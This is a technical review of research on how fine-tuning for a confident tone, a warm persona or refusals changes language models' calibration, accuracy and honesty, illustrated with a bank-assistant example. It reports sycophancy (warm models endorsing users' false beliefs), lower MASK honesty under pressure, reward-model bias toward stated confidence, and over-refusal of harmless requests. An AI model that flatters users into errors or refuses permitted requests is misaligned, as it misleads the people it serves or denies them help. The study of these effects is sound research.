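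Two studies that did not train for a confident tone also found that a model's internal confidence and the confidence it expresses can change separately. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that distillation, which trains one model on another's output, changed internal confidence but not necessarily how decisive the wording was. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training for accurate stated confidence seemed to change how the model put an existing signal into words.

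Seo and colleagues ran the closest thing to a neutral control when they tested each part of their training method separately. In one version, they fine-tuned with LoRA on about 1,000 short trivia questions with correct answers, using a loss that did not involve confidence. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, in per cent, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Trivia questions | MMLU |
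|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 → 23.0 | 21.0 → 22.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.9 → 13.3 | 26.9 → 27.7 |

The changes are under four points and go in both directions, so a small fine-tune on plain answers need not change stated confidence much. However, these answers contained no phrases like "without question". If an evaluator finds a ten-point rise after a tone fine-tune of similar size, they have some reason to suspect the wording, but a control trained on the bank's own conversations would be much better evidence.

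### Reward models that favour high confidence

Reinforcement learning can also teach confidence, because if the reward model in RLHF gives higher scores to confident replies, training will produce more of them. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, checked for this bias using RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse reply.

They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 and appended a rating to each reply. For example, one copy of a reply about cleaning a car might end with "Confidence: 9" and an otherwise identical copy with "Confidence: 2". The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number above the other, whether the reply was originally the better or the worse one. When the researchers gave the better reply a low number and the worse reply a high one, the models picked the worse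 reply much more often than before. The bias was weaker without the added instruction.

They also measured how such a reward model affects the chat model trained with it. They trained SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One run used ordinary prompts. Another used the same reward model but added the request for a rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows the ECE of Llama's stated confidence when it answered without writing out its reasoning, with accuracy in brackets.

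| Test | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with requests for a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.861 (12.2%) | 0.884 (11.0%) | 0.895 (10.5%) |
| School science | 0.093 (87.3%) | 0.068 (91.1%) | 0.096 (90.4%) |
| Common sense | 0.208 (71.8%) | 0.173 (76.4%) | 0.222 (77.5%) |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 (41.1%) | 0.425 (46.5%) | 0.548 (44.1%) |
| Counting objects | 0.505 (48.3%) | 0.508 (49.1%) | 0.497 (50.3%) |
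| Professional knowledge | 0.431 (48.0%) | 0.408 (50.5%) | 0.495 (50.1%) |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE on four of the six tests, although the paper describes its overall effect as a loss of calibration. On all four, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so the higher accuracy is enough to explain the lower ECE. For Mistral, ordinary PPO raised ECE on five of the six tests, but by at most 1.7 points.

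When Llama was asked to rate its confidence, its ECE was higher after PPO than before on five of the six tests, even though accuracy rose on four of those five. The exception was object counting, where the model got 50.3% of the answers right, with an ECE of 0.497 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model with that accuracy would get the same ECE and AUROC by rating every answer 10 out of 10. The mathematics results fit the same pattern.

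The researchers then repeated this run with the same prompts but a reward model that they had corrected for the bias. On all six tests, ECE was 2 to 15 points lower than with the uncorrected reward model. Because only the reward model differed, this is good evidence that the bias toward high numbers caused much of the overconfidence.

Leng and colleagues appended a confidence score to each reply and left the prose alone, so their results don't show that reward models score "without question" higher than "I believe". A reward model's bias towards confidence can affect SFT on rewritten replies only if the developer uses the model to choose among candidate rewrites. The bias matters more directly when the developer trains the tone with reinforcement learning. Sahoo rewarded words that sound certain, but he also rewarded agreement with the user, so his results can't isolate the effect of tone.

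The bias did more damage in the PPO run whose training prompts asked for a rating, because the model had a number to inflate. Ordinary tone data contains no such numbers, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect on stated percentages. But almost every reply in that data is worded assertively, so the model may learn to sound sure when asked for its confidence too.

### What to expect without a direct test

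Nobody seems to have compared the ECE of a model fine-tuned for a confident tone with that of its neutral control, although a small or unpublished experiment may exist. The rest of this section is therefore inference.

Fine-tuning for a confident tone will almost certainly change the model's wording, because that is what the loss rewards. The model's stated confidence may well rise too. In the models studied so far, stated confidence is only loosely tied to accuracy, and Proskurina and colleagues found that it rose sharply from base to chat model, though that step involved far more training than a change of tone does. It is hardest to predict whether the answer probabilities will become sharper. By the token-level argument, this is more likely when the training replies repeat the answers the model already rates most probable, but nobody seems to have tested whether the sharpening carries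 over to new questions.

Besides the assertive model and its neutral control, a developer can train a third copy on the same replies rewritten to sound hesitant. Suppose the control states 85% confidence on average. If the assertive copy states 90% and the hesitant copy 78%, the tone is probably causing the difference, since all three copies trained on the same facts. If both rewritten copies state 90%, the rewriting process is a more likely cause than the tone. The hesitant copy is especially useful when the original model's stated confidence is already near the top of the scale, because a drop can reveal an effect of tone when there is little room for a rise.

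## Fine-tuning for a warm or agreeable persona

Researchers have tested warm personas far more thoroughly than confident tones, but nearly all of the tests measured accuracy rather than confidence. Two large studies reached different conclusions about whether warmth itself makes a model less accurate. Only one experiment, a small one, seems to have measured calibration after training a model to agree, and its results are consistent with no change.

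### Five models trained for warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on warm rewrites of 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. They used the models from the end of the second epoch because further training added little warmth. They compared each warm model with its original on 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the free-text answers. Two of the researchers marked a sample of 235 answers, and GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90% and with the other on 86%.

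The warm models had higher error rates on all four question sets, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and question sets.

The study's best-known figure is larger, a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, and comes from the abstract of the 2025 preprint. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), the press release for the later version that *Nature* published in April 2026, describes the effect as 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes. These are different quantities. If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, 10 per cent more mistakes would raise that to 22%, while a rise of 10 percentage points would take it to 30%.

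The table gives the preprint's results for each model, as the change in accuracy after warmth training, in percentage points, over all four question sets. In the sad condition, the user's message mentioned, for example, having received bad news and struggling to focus. In the false-belief condition, the user mentioned having told some friends a wrong answer.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
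|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.2 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Small | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

On plain questions, only Mistral Small lost more than ten points of accuracy. Losses reached the range given in the abstract mostly when the user was sad, and GPT-4o's did not reach it even then. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that sadness raised the average effect of warmth to 11.9 points, but the increase came from Qwen and the two Llama models, while Mistral Small and GPT-4o lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions. Warmth had a smaller effect when the user expressed admiration for the model (5.2 points), and anger and happiness made no significant difference on average.

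Across the study's emotional and social contexts, warm models' error rates averaged 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 7.6 points higher when the user didn't. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm model responded to the myth that coughing prevents heart attacks by saying it was fascinating that coughing could bring relief.

### What their controls rule out

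Lost knowledge doesn't seem to explain the mistakes. Four of the five warm models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU, while Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points. All five came close to the originals on school mathematics. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but controlling for length only reduced the estimated effect from 7.4 points to 7.0.

The most informative control was a cold tone. For Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers had GPT-4o make the warm replies direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained on them with the same settings. On plain questions, the cold Qwen scored 81.4%, compared with 82.6% for the original model. The cold Llama scored 85.4%, seven percentage points above its original. When a sad user stated a false belief, the cold Qwen answered 76.6% of questions correctly, compared with 49.3% for the warm Qwen.

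The cold models' results are good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to make a model less accurate. But directness could improve accuracy and hide a general loss from fine-tuning, so a cold model isn't a neutral control. For example, if fine-tuning in any tone lowered Llama's accuracy by three points and a cold style raised it by ten, the cold model would be seven points ahead of the original. Warmth would then account for only 1.8 of the 4.8 points the warm Llama lost on plain questions. This explanation works less well for Qwen, because a cold style would have had to cancel a general loss of several points almost exactly.

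Refusals also complicate the comparison. Except on the disinformation questions, the researchers excluded replies in which a model declined to answer or claimed not to know. The original Llama 3.1 70B declined 633 medical prompts and the warm version only 50. For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 708 and 56. If the original models declined the questions they found hardest, excluding those replies raised their measured accuracy. Part of the warm Llamas' lower accuracy may therefore come from their higher coverage, meaning the larger share of questions they answered. Coverage can't explain the whole effect, since Mistral Small declined more often after warmth training and still lost accuracy.

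### The same conversations without the warm tone

Shi and colleagues added the missing arm, a model fine-tuned on the original replies. They used the same source of conversations but a much larger sample of 15,870, and prepared it in three versions:

- no tone, which kept the original replies;
- warm, which used the warmth instructions from the earlier study;
- adaptive, which used a direct, firm, professional or warm tone depending on the subject.

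They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model on each version of the training data and tested them on 11 benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on three that measure factual knowledge. Each cell lists the percentages for the original, no-tone and warm models, in that order.

| Model | Misconceptions | Trivia | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
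| Qwen3 8B | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

Over these nine comparisons, the no-tone models lost an average of 6.3 points and the warm models 5.9. Without the control, the warm models' loss, which is close to the 7.4 points that Ibrahim and colleagues found, would have looked like an effect of warmth. The pattern is similar on the wider set of tests. In the 30 combinations of model and test that exclude the empathy benchmark, the no-tone model did worse than the warm one in 16, better in 11, and the same in three.

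Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differed from the tests. The conversations ran over several turns and ranged from stories to computer code, while most tests asked a single question with a definite answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment gives more direct evidence of the damage done by ordinary fine-tuning on this data than of its cause.

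The control is also imperfect because the no-tone replies are old ChatGPT text, while the warm replies went through a rewriting step that may have improved them in other ways. If so, the comparison understates the harm from warmth. Most of the differences between the no-tone and warm models are also small. With 500 trivia questions, the standard error of an accuracy figure is about two points, so the four-point differences for Llama and Qwen3 could be chance. The nine-point difference for DeepSeek-R1, where the no-tone model did worse, is harder to attribute to chance.

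### Can both studies be right?

Llama 3.1 8B is the only model that both teams used, and their results for it differ little. Ibrahim and colleagues found a loss of only 0.2 points on plain questions. Shi and colleagues found that the warm version was within four points of the no-tone version on all three factual tests.

The amount of training may explain much of the remaining difference. Shi and colleagues trained for one epoch in batches of 32, or about 500 steps, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their open models for two epochs in batches of 16, with half that learning rate. That is about 200 steps if each conversation was one training example. Heavier training probably does more general damage, which makes any effect of tone harder to see. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models show little general damage from the lighter training, so the effect of tone is clearer.

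Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free text. Most of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, while making more mistakes in conversation, so multiple-choice tests might miss the effects of warmth. On trivia, Shi and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference wording after some normalisation, which can mark a correct but chatty answer wrong.

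Shi and colleagues also didn't test these no-tone and warm models on factual questions that included a false belief. Their sycophancy test described a user with a stated view, then asked about philosophy, research opinions and politics. Llama 3.1 8B chose the user's view on about 96% of these questions before any fine-tuning, so a warm tone could hardly have increased that rate.

The evidence for an effect of warmth is therefore weakest on plain questions, where a neutral control lost as much. It is strongest when the user is sad or mistaken, but neither study ran a neutral control on such questions. Those conversations are the main concern for a warm bank assistant, because a customer who finds an unexpected fee may be both upset and wrong about the reason for it.

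### Training data closer to the task

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from sources that resembled their tests, including mathematics, logic, medicine, safety and mental health counselling. One version used the warm tone throughout. The other used a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one only for emotional support.

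Most of the losses disappeared. On the same nine factual comparisons, the uniformly warm models lost an average of 0.6 points and the adaptive models 1.9. This supports the idea that warmth need not lower scores much, but it doesn't prove that the closer data prevented the losses. Some of the examples came from the training portions of the benchmarks themselves, so the models were trained on the kind of question used to test them. With 4,803 examples in batches of 32, training also took only about 150 steps, less than a third as many as with the conversations. The shorter training alone could have reduced the losses. There was no version without a tone, so the effect of either tone on scores remains unknown.

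One loss remained, on the MASK benchmark, which compares what a model writes under pressure with what it appears to believe under neutral questioning. For example, a prompt may demand an article arguing that the Moon landing was a hoax. A model scores as honest when its reply doesn't contradict its own belief. The table shows honesty scores over 125 such prompts, in per cent.

| Model | Original | Warm throughout | Adaptive tone |
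|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68 | 55 | 62 |

Llama's score fell by 23 points with uniform warmth and by 8 with the adaptive tone. With 125 prompts, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the smaller fall could be noise from the sample of prompts, but the larger one is too big. Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, which makes an effect of tone more credible. But MASK scores also changed widely after training on the conversations, where the adaptive tone raised Llama's score by 20 points and the no-tone version lowered it by 16. Without repeated training runs, no single figure is strong evidence.

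A lower MASK score means that the model's replies depart from its beliefs more often. The probabilities it assigns to answer letters under a neutral prompt could therefore stay well calibrated while the replies that users read become less reliable.

Shi and colleagues also tested the models with emotional remarks added to the questions. On trivia, the remarks lowered the original Llama's score by four points and the uniformly warm version's by five. For DeepSeek-R1, the drops were four points for the original and one for the uniformly warm version. These results don't match the strong effect of sadness in the earlier study, but the warm models here had only the short, task-aligned training.

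They also trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, using a reward based mainly on empathy. In a single run, the model's score on a counselling benchmark rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia accuracy and MASK honesty each fell by about six points.

### What lost accuracy would do to calibration

Neither team recorded the models' confidence. The effect on calibration therefore has to be an inference from the definition of the confidence gap:

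change in gap = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

If accuracy falls by 7.4 points and mean confidence stays the same, the gap between them (confidence minus accuracy) rises by 7.4 points. A model with 80% mean confidence and 75% accuracy would go from 5 points overconfident to 12.4. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the gap would rise by 27.5 points when the user is sad and mistaken, again if confidence stays the same. An underconfident model would seem better calibrated even though it had only become less accurate. With 60% mean confidence and 70% accuracy, its gap would shrink from −10 to −2.6 points.

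Confidence may not stay the same after warm fine-tuning. Warm training data don't train a model to lower its confidence on the questions it now gets wrong, but if fine-tuning has degraded the model's knowledge, its answer probabilities may flatten, and its confidence would fall along with its accuracy. Warm wording can also sound less sure about things that are certain. In an example from Rocher and colleagues, the original model confirmed that the Moon landings were real, while the warm model replied that opinions differed.

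A user's wrong suggestion can make an agreeable model less confident in the right answer or, if the model is agreeable enough, lead it to give the wrong answer confidently. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital, and its logits for Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth are 4, 2, 1 and 1, which gives Canberra a probability of 81%. If the user says "I think it's Sydney" and the model's agreeableness adds 1.5 to Sydney's logit, the model still answers Canberra, but with 59% confidence. If agreeableness adds 3, the model answers Sydney with 71% confidence.

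An agreeable model's calibration in use depends on how often its users are right. For example, a model with 85% mean confidence might answer correctly 95% of the time when the user suggests the right answer and 50% of the time when the user suggests a wrong one. If 80% of suggestions are right, its accuracy is 86% and it looks almost perfectly calibrated. If only 20% are right, its accuracy is 59% and it is 26 points overconfident. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only wrong suggestions, so their figures don't measure the benefit of agreeing with a user who is right. Evaluators should test both right and wrong suggestions, in roughly the proportion they expect from real users, and report the results for each separately.

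### A direct measurement of calibration

Sahoo compared three versions of Qwen3 8B: the original, a neutral model and an agreeable one. The neutral model came from one epoch of SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The agreeable model came from reinforcement learning on the same questions, with prompts that suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generated four replies to each prompt and raised the probability of those that scored above the group's average. Keywords determined the score. A reply counted as agreement if it contained the planted answer or a word such as "yes" or "exactly", and no word such as "wrong" or "actually". The separate bonus for certain-sounding words covered eleven words, seven of which also counted as agreement.

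Sahoo measured letter probabilities on 1,000 MMLU questions in mathematics, biology, physics, world history and moral scenarios. The last column of the table gives ECE after a correction called matrix scaling, on the 800 questions that Sahoo didn't use to fit it.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (95% interval) | ECE after matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) | 0.060 |
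| Neutral | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081 to 0.130) | 0.037 |
| Agreeable | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135) | 0.042 |

The agreeable model's ECE is 0.006 above the original's (p = 0.38) and 0.005 above the neutral model's (p = 0.41). Sahoo acknowledges that the result isn't significant and uses "calibration collapse" to describe where the trend is heading. But chance could easily produce differences this small, so they don't establish a trend, and the title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, greatly overstates the result.

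The experiment doesn't prove that agreeableness is harmless to calibration either. If the intervals are treated as independent, the agreeable model's ECE could be anywhere from about 0.03 below the original's to 0.04 above it. That range rules out a severe loss of calibration on these questions but not a moderate one. Sahoo estimates that detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, but the width of the intervals suggests that it would take far more unless the evaluator paired the models' results.

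There are also reasons to think that this test would miss the effect of an agreeable persona:

- The test questions contained no suggestion from a user, although the training rewarded the model for going along with one.
- Sahoo measured only letter probabilities. A reward for certain-sounding words would more plausibly change the wording of replies or the stated confidence.
- The paper doesn't report how often the model agreed with wrong answers after training. Before training, Qwen3 corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts, and a rise in the training loss is the main sign that its behaviour changed.

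The planted answers may have made the task harder to learn. Sahoo took each one from another question, so some were absurd. In one prompt, the planted answer for who painted Degas's *The Dance Class* was Keanu Reeves. A bank customer's mistaken belief would usually be more plausible, and a model might agree with it more easily. Sahoo suggests training directly on replies that agree with the user, which is closer to how many developers would build a persona.

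The "base model" in Sahoo's paper is a chat model. Sahoo describes it as the raw pretrained weights, but the settings list it as Qwen3-8B, the version trained to chat. The version with only pretraining is Qwen3-8B-Base. In the discussion, Sahoo also attributes the model's resistance to wrong answers to instruction tuning. The comparison therefore starts from a chat model, as a developer's would, and doesn't measure the effect of training a base model to chat.

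### Did rescaling leave some damage behind?

Matrix scaling adjusts the four letter probabilities Z with a 4 × 4 matrix W and four offsets b:

Ẑ = softmax(W log Z + b)

Unlike temperature scaling, it can change which answer the model picks. Sahoo fitted its 20 parameters on 200 questions. ECE fell by 40% to 64% in the three models, and accuracy rose by 1.5 to 3 points.

After rescaling, the agreeable model's ECE was 0.042 and the neutral model's was 0.037. Sahoo interprets this gap as miscalibration that rescaling can't remove. But the original model, which had no agreeable training, had the highest ECE after rescaling, at 0.060, so a higher ECE isn't a reliable sign of lasting damage from that training. The neutral model also needed a larger correction than the agreeable one, judging by how far W was from the value that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

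The remaining errors are also about as small as this test can measure. With 800 questions in 11 bins, each bin holds about 73 answers. By the earlier formula for chance error, a perfectly calibrated model with this accuracy would still have an ECE of roughly 0.04. Both fine-tuned models are at that level, so chance may account for all of their remaining error. Sahoo gives no confidence intervals for the rescaled figures.

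Sahoo also repeated the correction with different numbers of fitting questions, always testing on the rest of the 1,000.

| Questions used for fitting | Neutral ECE | Agreeable ECE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.108 | 0.077 | −0.031 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.052 | +0.006 |
| 150 | 0.043 | 0.050 | +0.007 |
| 200 | 0.037 | 0.042 | +0.005 |
| 300 | 0.051 | 0.065 | +0.014 |
| 400 | 0.046 | 0.064 | +0.018 |
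| 500 | 0.040 | 0.066 | +0.026 |

The agreeable model does better in the first row, but 50 questions are too few to fit 20 numbers. It does worse in the other six rows, which is the best evidence for Sahoo's claim. However, those rows aren't independent tests. They reuse one shuffled list of questions and one training run per model, so a few unlucky questions late in the list could affect every row. With 500 test questions, a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of about 0.05, which lies between the two results in the last row. Several training runs and a few thousand new questions would settle whether the difference is real.

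### Personality prompts

A developer can also give a model a persona without training, by describing it in the prompt. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging with Personality and Confidence* with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Llama 3. Each prompt gave the model a high or low level of one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The model then rated a document's relevance to a web search from 0 to 3 and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared these judgements with those of human assessors.

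Some personalities reduced overconfidence. A model playing someone low in conscientiousness was less confident when it was wrong, and had the best balance between overconfidence and underconfidence. High neuroticism also reduced confidence in wrong judgements, but it lowered confidence in right ones too. High conscientiousness made the model highly confident in its right judgements but too confident in its wrong ones.

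A persona can therefore improve stated confidence as well as harm it. High agreeableness is probably the closest of these traits to warmth, but low agreeableness most consistently brought the model's judgements closer to people's. With DeepSeek-V3 on one collection of searches, low agreeableness raised agreement with the human assessors from 0.275 to 0.308, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The task was also narrow, and a relevance judgement has a less definite right answer than a trivia question.

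A persona is easy to try as a prompt, but the result may not predict what fine-tuning will do. Ibrahim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a system prompt with their warmth instructions, and its accuracy on plain questions rose by 4.4 points, whereas fine-tuning on warm replies lowered it by 4.8. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the prompt lowered accuracy by 4.1 points and fine-tuning lowered it by 9.7. Shi and colleagues found that the same kind of prompt also affected models differently, cutting GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73% to 62% but raising Llama 3.1 8B's from 66% to 69%.

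## Fine-tuning for refusals

Refusal training changes whether a model answers a question, while training for tone or persona changes how it answers. This makes the effect of refusal training on calibration harder to measure, because a refused question has no answer to mark right or wrong. Refusal training can lower a model's ECE without changing its confidence in any answer, because refused questions are left out of the calculation.

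### Safety refusals and "I don't know"

A bank might want its assistant to decline two questions for different reasons. One customer asks how to open an account in a relative's name without telling her. The model could probably explain how, but it shouldn't, so this calls for a safety refusal. Another customer asks what the bank's mortgage rate was in March 1994. The question is harmless, but the model will probably get it wrong, so it should say "I don't know".

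*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, gives three reasons for a model not to answer. The question may have no answer, the model may lack the knowledge, or the answer may conflict with human values. Only the second depends on how likely the model is to be right, so a model should refuse to explain how to break into a flat even if it is 99% sure of the method.

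In papers about refusals, "calibrating" usually means tuning which requests a model refuses and how often. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses the word this way for a method that sets refusal rates without retraining. A model could refuse exactly the requests its developer wants it to refuse and still be overconfident in its other answers.

### What refusal training changes

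Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the training apologies, but the first few matter most, because a reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but" nearly always ends as a refusal. Suppose the bank trains its assistant to decline tax advice, and the original model opens with an apology on 2% of tax questions. If fine-tuning adds 6 to the log-odds of that opening, the model will refuse about 89% of them. Part of the increase will probably spread to similar questions. If a simple question about the current sales tax rate also starts at 2% and its log-odds rise by 3, the model will refuse it about 29% of the time.

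Like the tone data, the refusal examples don't show whether the model would have answered correctly. The assistant will therefore refuse tax questions it would have got right and keep answering pension questions it gets wrong.

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know" by testing it first and attaching that refusal only to questions it is likely to get wrong. The model still has to judge from the wording of a new question whether it would get that one wrong too. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B this way, using estimates of how likely the model's own answers were to be right. The model chose which questions to decline no better than a copy trained on another model's estimates. Moon concludes that it had learned which questions are hard in general, rather than where its own knowledge ended. In a single run with Qwen2.5 7B, training on the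 model's own estimates worked slightly better.

Refusal training can also lower a model's confidence in its answers. When answers are single letters, the refusal competes with them for the first token, and the loss lowers each letter's logit in proportion to its probability. Suppose the model gives a refusal 10% probability and divides the rest among four letters with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1. A gradient step of size one lowers the logit of A by 0.73 but that of B by only 0.10. Among the letters alone, the confidence in A falls from 0.81 to 0.69. This is an inference from the loss, and it applies to questions like the refused ones. In free text, the apology competes with other opening words, so this effect would not lower the logit of a word such as "Canberra" later in the reply.

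### Over-refusal

If the apology spreads to harmless requests, the model will probably over-refuse. For *The Art of Saying No*, Brahman, Kumar and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of requests that a model should decline for many reasons besides safety, such as incomplete questions. They found that training a chat model directly on refusals could cause over-refusal and a loss of general ability, while low-rank adapters such as LoRA gave a better balance between declining the right requests and keeping general ability. Wen and colleagues describe LoRA's role here as regularisation, which limits how much training can change the model. These results cover refusals and general ability, so they don't show whether LoRA also protects calibration.

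The wording of the refusals may also contribute. *Refuse without Refusal* separates the stock apology in each training reply from the explanation. Training on apologies made models rely on superficial cues to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety comparable.

Jain and colleagues' method lets developers adjust, after training, how readily a model refuses. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from the dataset by Brahman and colleagues, with a marker at the start of each reply showing whether it was a refusal or a response. The trained model predicts one of these markers before it writes anything else. A developer can then make the model refuse only when the probability of the refusal marker exceeds a chosen threshold.

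The test set contained 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Raising the refusal threshold reduced false refusals but also let through more requests that the model should have refused. When the training data included about 1,000 examples of harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, the model with markers offered a better trade-off between the two kinds of error than a model trained without markers.

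The marker's probability measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing, not its confidence in an answer. It could still be calibrated, in the sense that the model should refuse 80% of the requests with a refusal probability of 0.8. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probability may not be perfectly calibrated, and they try a range of thresholds instead of relying on its value.

### Answer letters hide refusals

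A softmax over the four answer letters hides refusals just as it hides a new greeting. Suppose refusal training raises the logit of "I" to 6 on the question where the answer letters have logits of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The four letters together now have only 14% of the probability, but A's confidence is still 0.81. If this happened on every question in a test, the accuracy and ECE would match the original model's, although the fine-tuned model would refuse most of the questions.

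Using A's unscaled probability, 12%, is no better, because it would make the model look badly underconfident in an answer it seldom gives. The evaluator should report the letters' total probability beside the 0.81, as an estimate of how often the model will answer.

Moon ran this kind of check when comparing models after SFT with the same models after preference training. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 points across four model families. It rose by the same amount on questions where the answer letters had at least half the probability at both stages, so probability moving away from the letters doesn't explain the rise.

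### Refusals change which questions count

A written refusal contains no answer, so many evaluators drop refused questions and score the rest. The fine-tuned model is then scored on a different set of questions from the original model.

Suppose the bank trains its original model to refuse, and the fine-tuned model refuses 300 of the 1,000 test questions. The original would have answered 200 of those 300 correctly. The fine-tuned model gives the same answers as the original to the other 700, with the same confidence. The table uses invented figures to show one way the refusals could be distributed.

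| Confidence | Refused | Refused, would have been right | Answered | Answered and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 45 | 200 | 105 (52.5%) |
| 0.75 | 100 | 65 | 200 | 145 (72.5%) |
| 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 300 | 270 (90%) |

The original model was five points overconfident at every confidence level, with an ECE of 0.05. The fine-tuned model has an ECE of 0.036 on the 700 questions it answered, but the original model scores the same on those questions, so fine-tuning did not improve the model's confidence. The ECE fell only because the refusals removed slightly more than their share of mistakes at the two lower confidence levels.

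Accuracy has also risen, from 72% to 74.3% (520 of 700 answers). But the bank could have withheld 300 answers without any fine-tuning, by dropping those in which the original model was least confident. That would have left 570 right answers out of 700, or 81.4%. Refusing 300 questions at random would leave accuracy at 72% on average, so the trained refusals achieve about a quarter of the gain from dropping the least confident answers.

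Moon's selection regret expresses this as a single number. It counts the right answers lost through the model's refusals, subtracts those lost by dropping the same number of least confident answers, and divides by the number of refusals. For the bank it is (200 − 150)/300, or 0.17. Across 12 versions of open models, regret measured against P(True) averaged 0.068 and ranged from −0.290 to 0.188. It also depended on how Moon treated answers that changed from one prompt to another.

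Refusals also reduce the number of answers that pass the bank's threshold of 0.9. Customers used to receive 400 answers, 40 of them wrong, and now receive 300, 30 of them wrong. The error rate is still 10%, but the bank has lost 90 right answers to avoid 10 wrong ones. If the refused questions go to staff, their queue grows from 600 to 700.

### How to score a refusal

The simplest score is accuracy on the answered questions, but a model can raise it by refusing all but the easiest ones. Counting every refusal as a failure favors guessing, because a wrong guess scores no worse than a refusal. Other scores assign refusals their own value.

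Moon uses a rule from Kalai and colleagues, in which a threshold t sets the cost of a mistake. A right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t):

U = (number right − t/(1 − t) × number wrong) / number of questions

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering improves the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. The bank can choose t according to how much harm a wrong answer does.

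An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, compare the fine-tuned model with the original. They treat a question as known if the original got it right and as unknown if it didn't. The fine-tuned model should answer the known questions and decline the unknown ones. Let R be the number of known questions it answers correctly, W the number of known questions it now gets wrong, K the number of known questions it declines, M the number of unknown questions it answers wrongly and D the number of unknown questions it declines. Then:

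F1 for answering = 2R / (2R + 2W + K + M)

F1 for abstaining = 2D / (K + M + 2D)

The reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores, scaled to run from 0 to 100. For the bank's refusal-trained model, R is 520, W is 0, K is 200, M is 180 and D is 100, which gives F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.34 and a reliability score of 47. The table compares this model with three alternatives.

| Model | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers, share of all questions | U at t = 0.75 | Reliability |
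|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, answers everything | 72% | 72% | −0.12 | 0 |
| Refusal-trained | 74.3% | 52% | −0.02 | 47 |
| Original without its 300 least confident answers | 81.4% | 57% | 0.18 | 63 |
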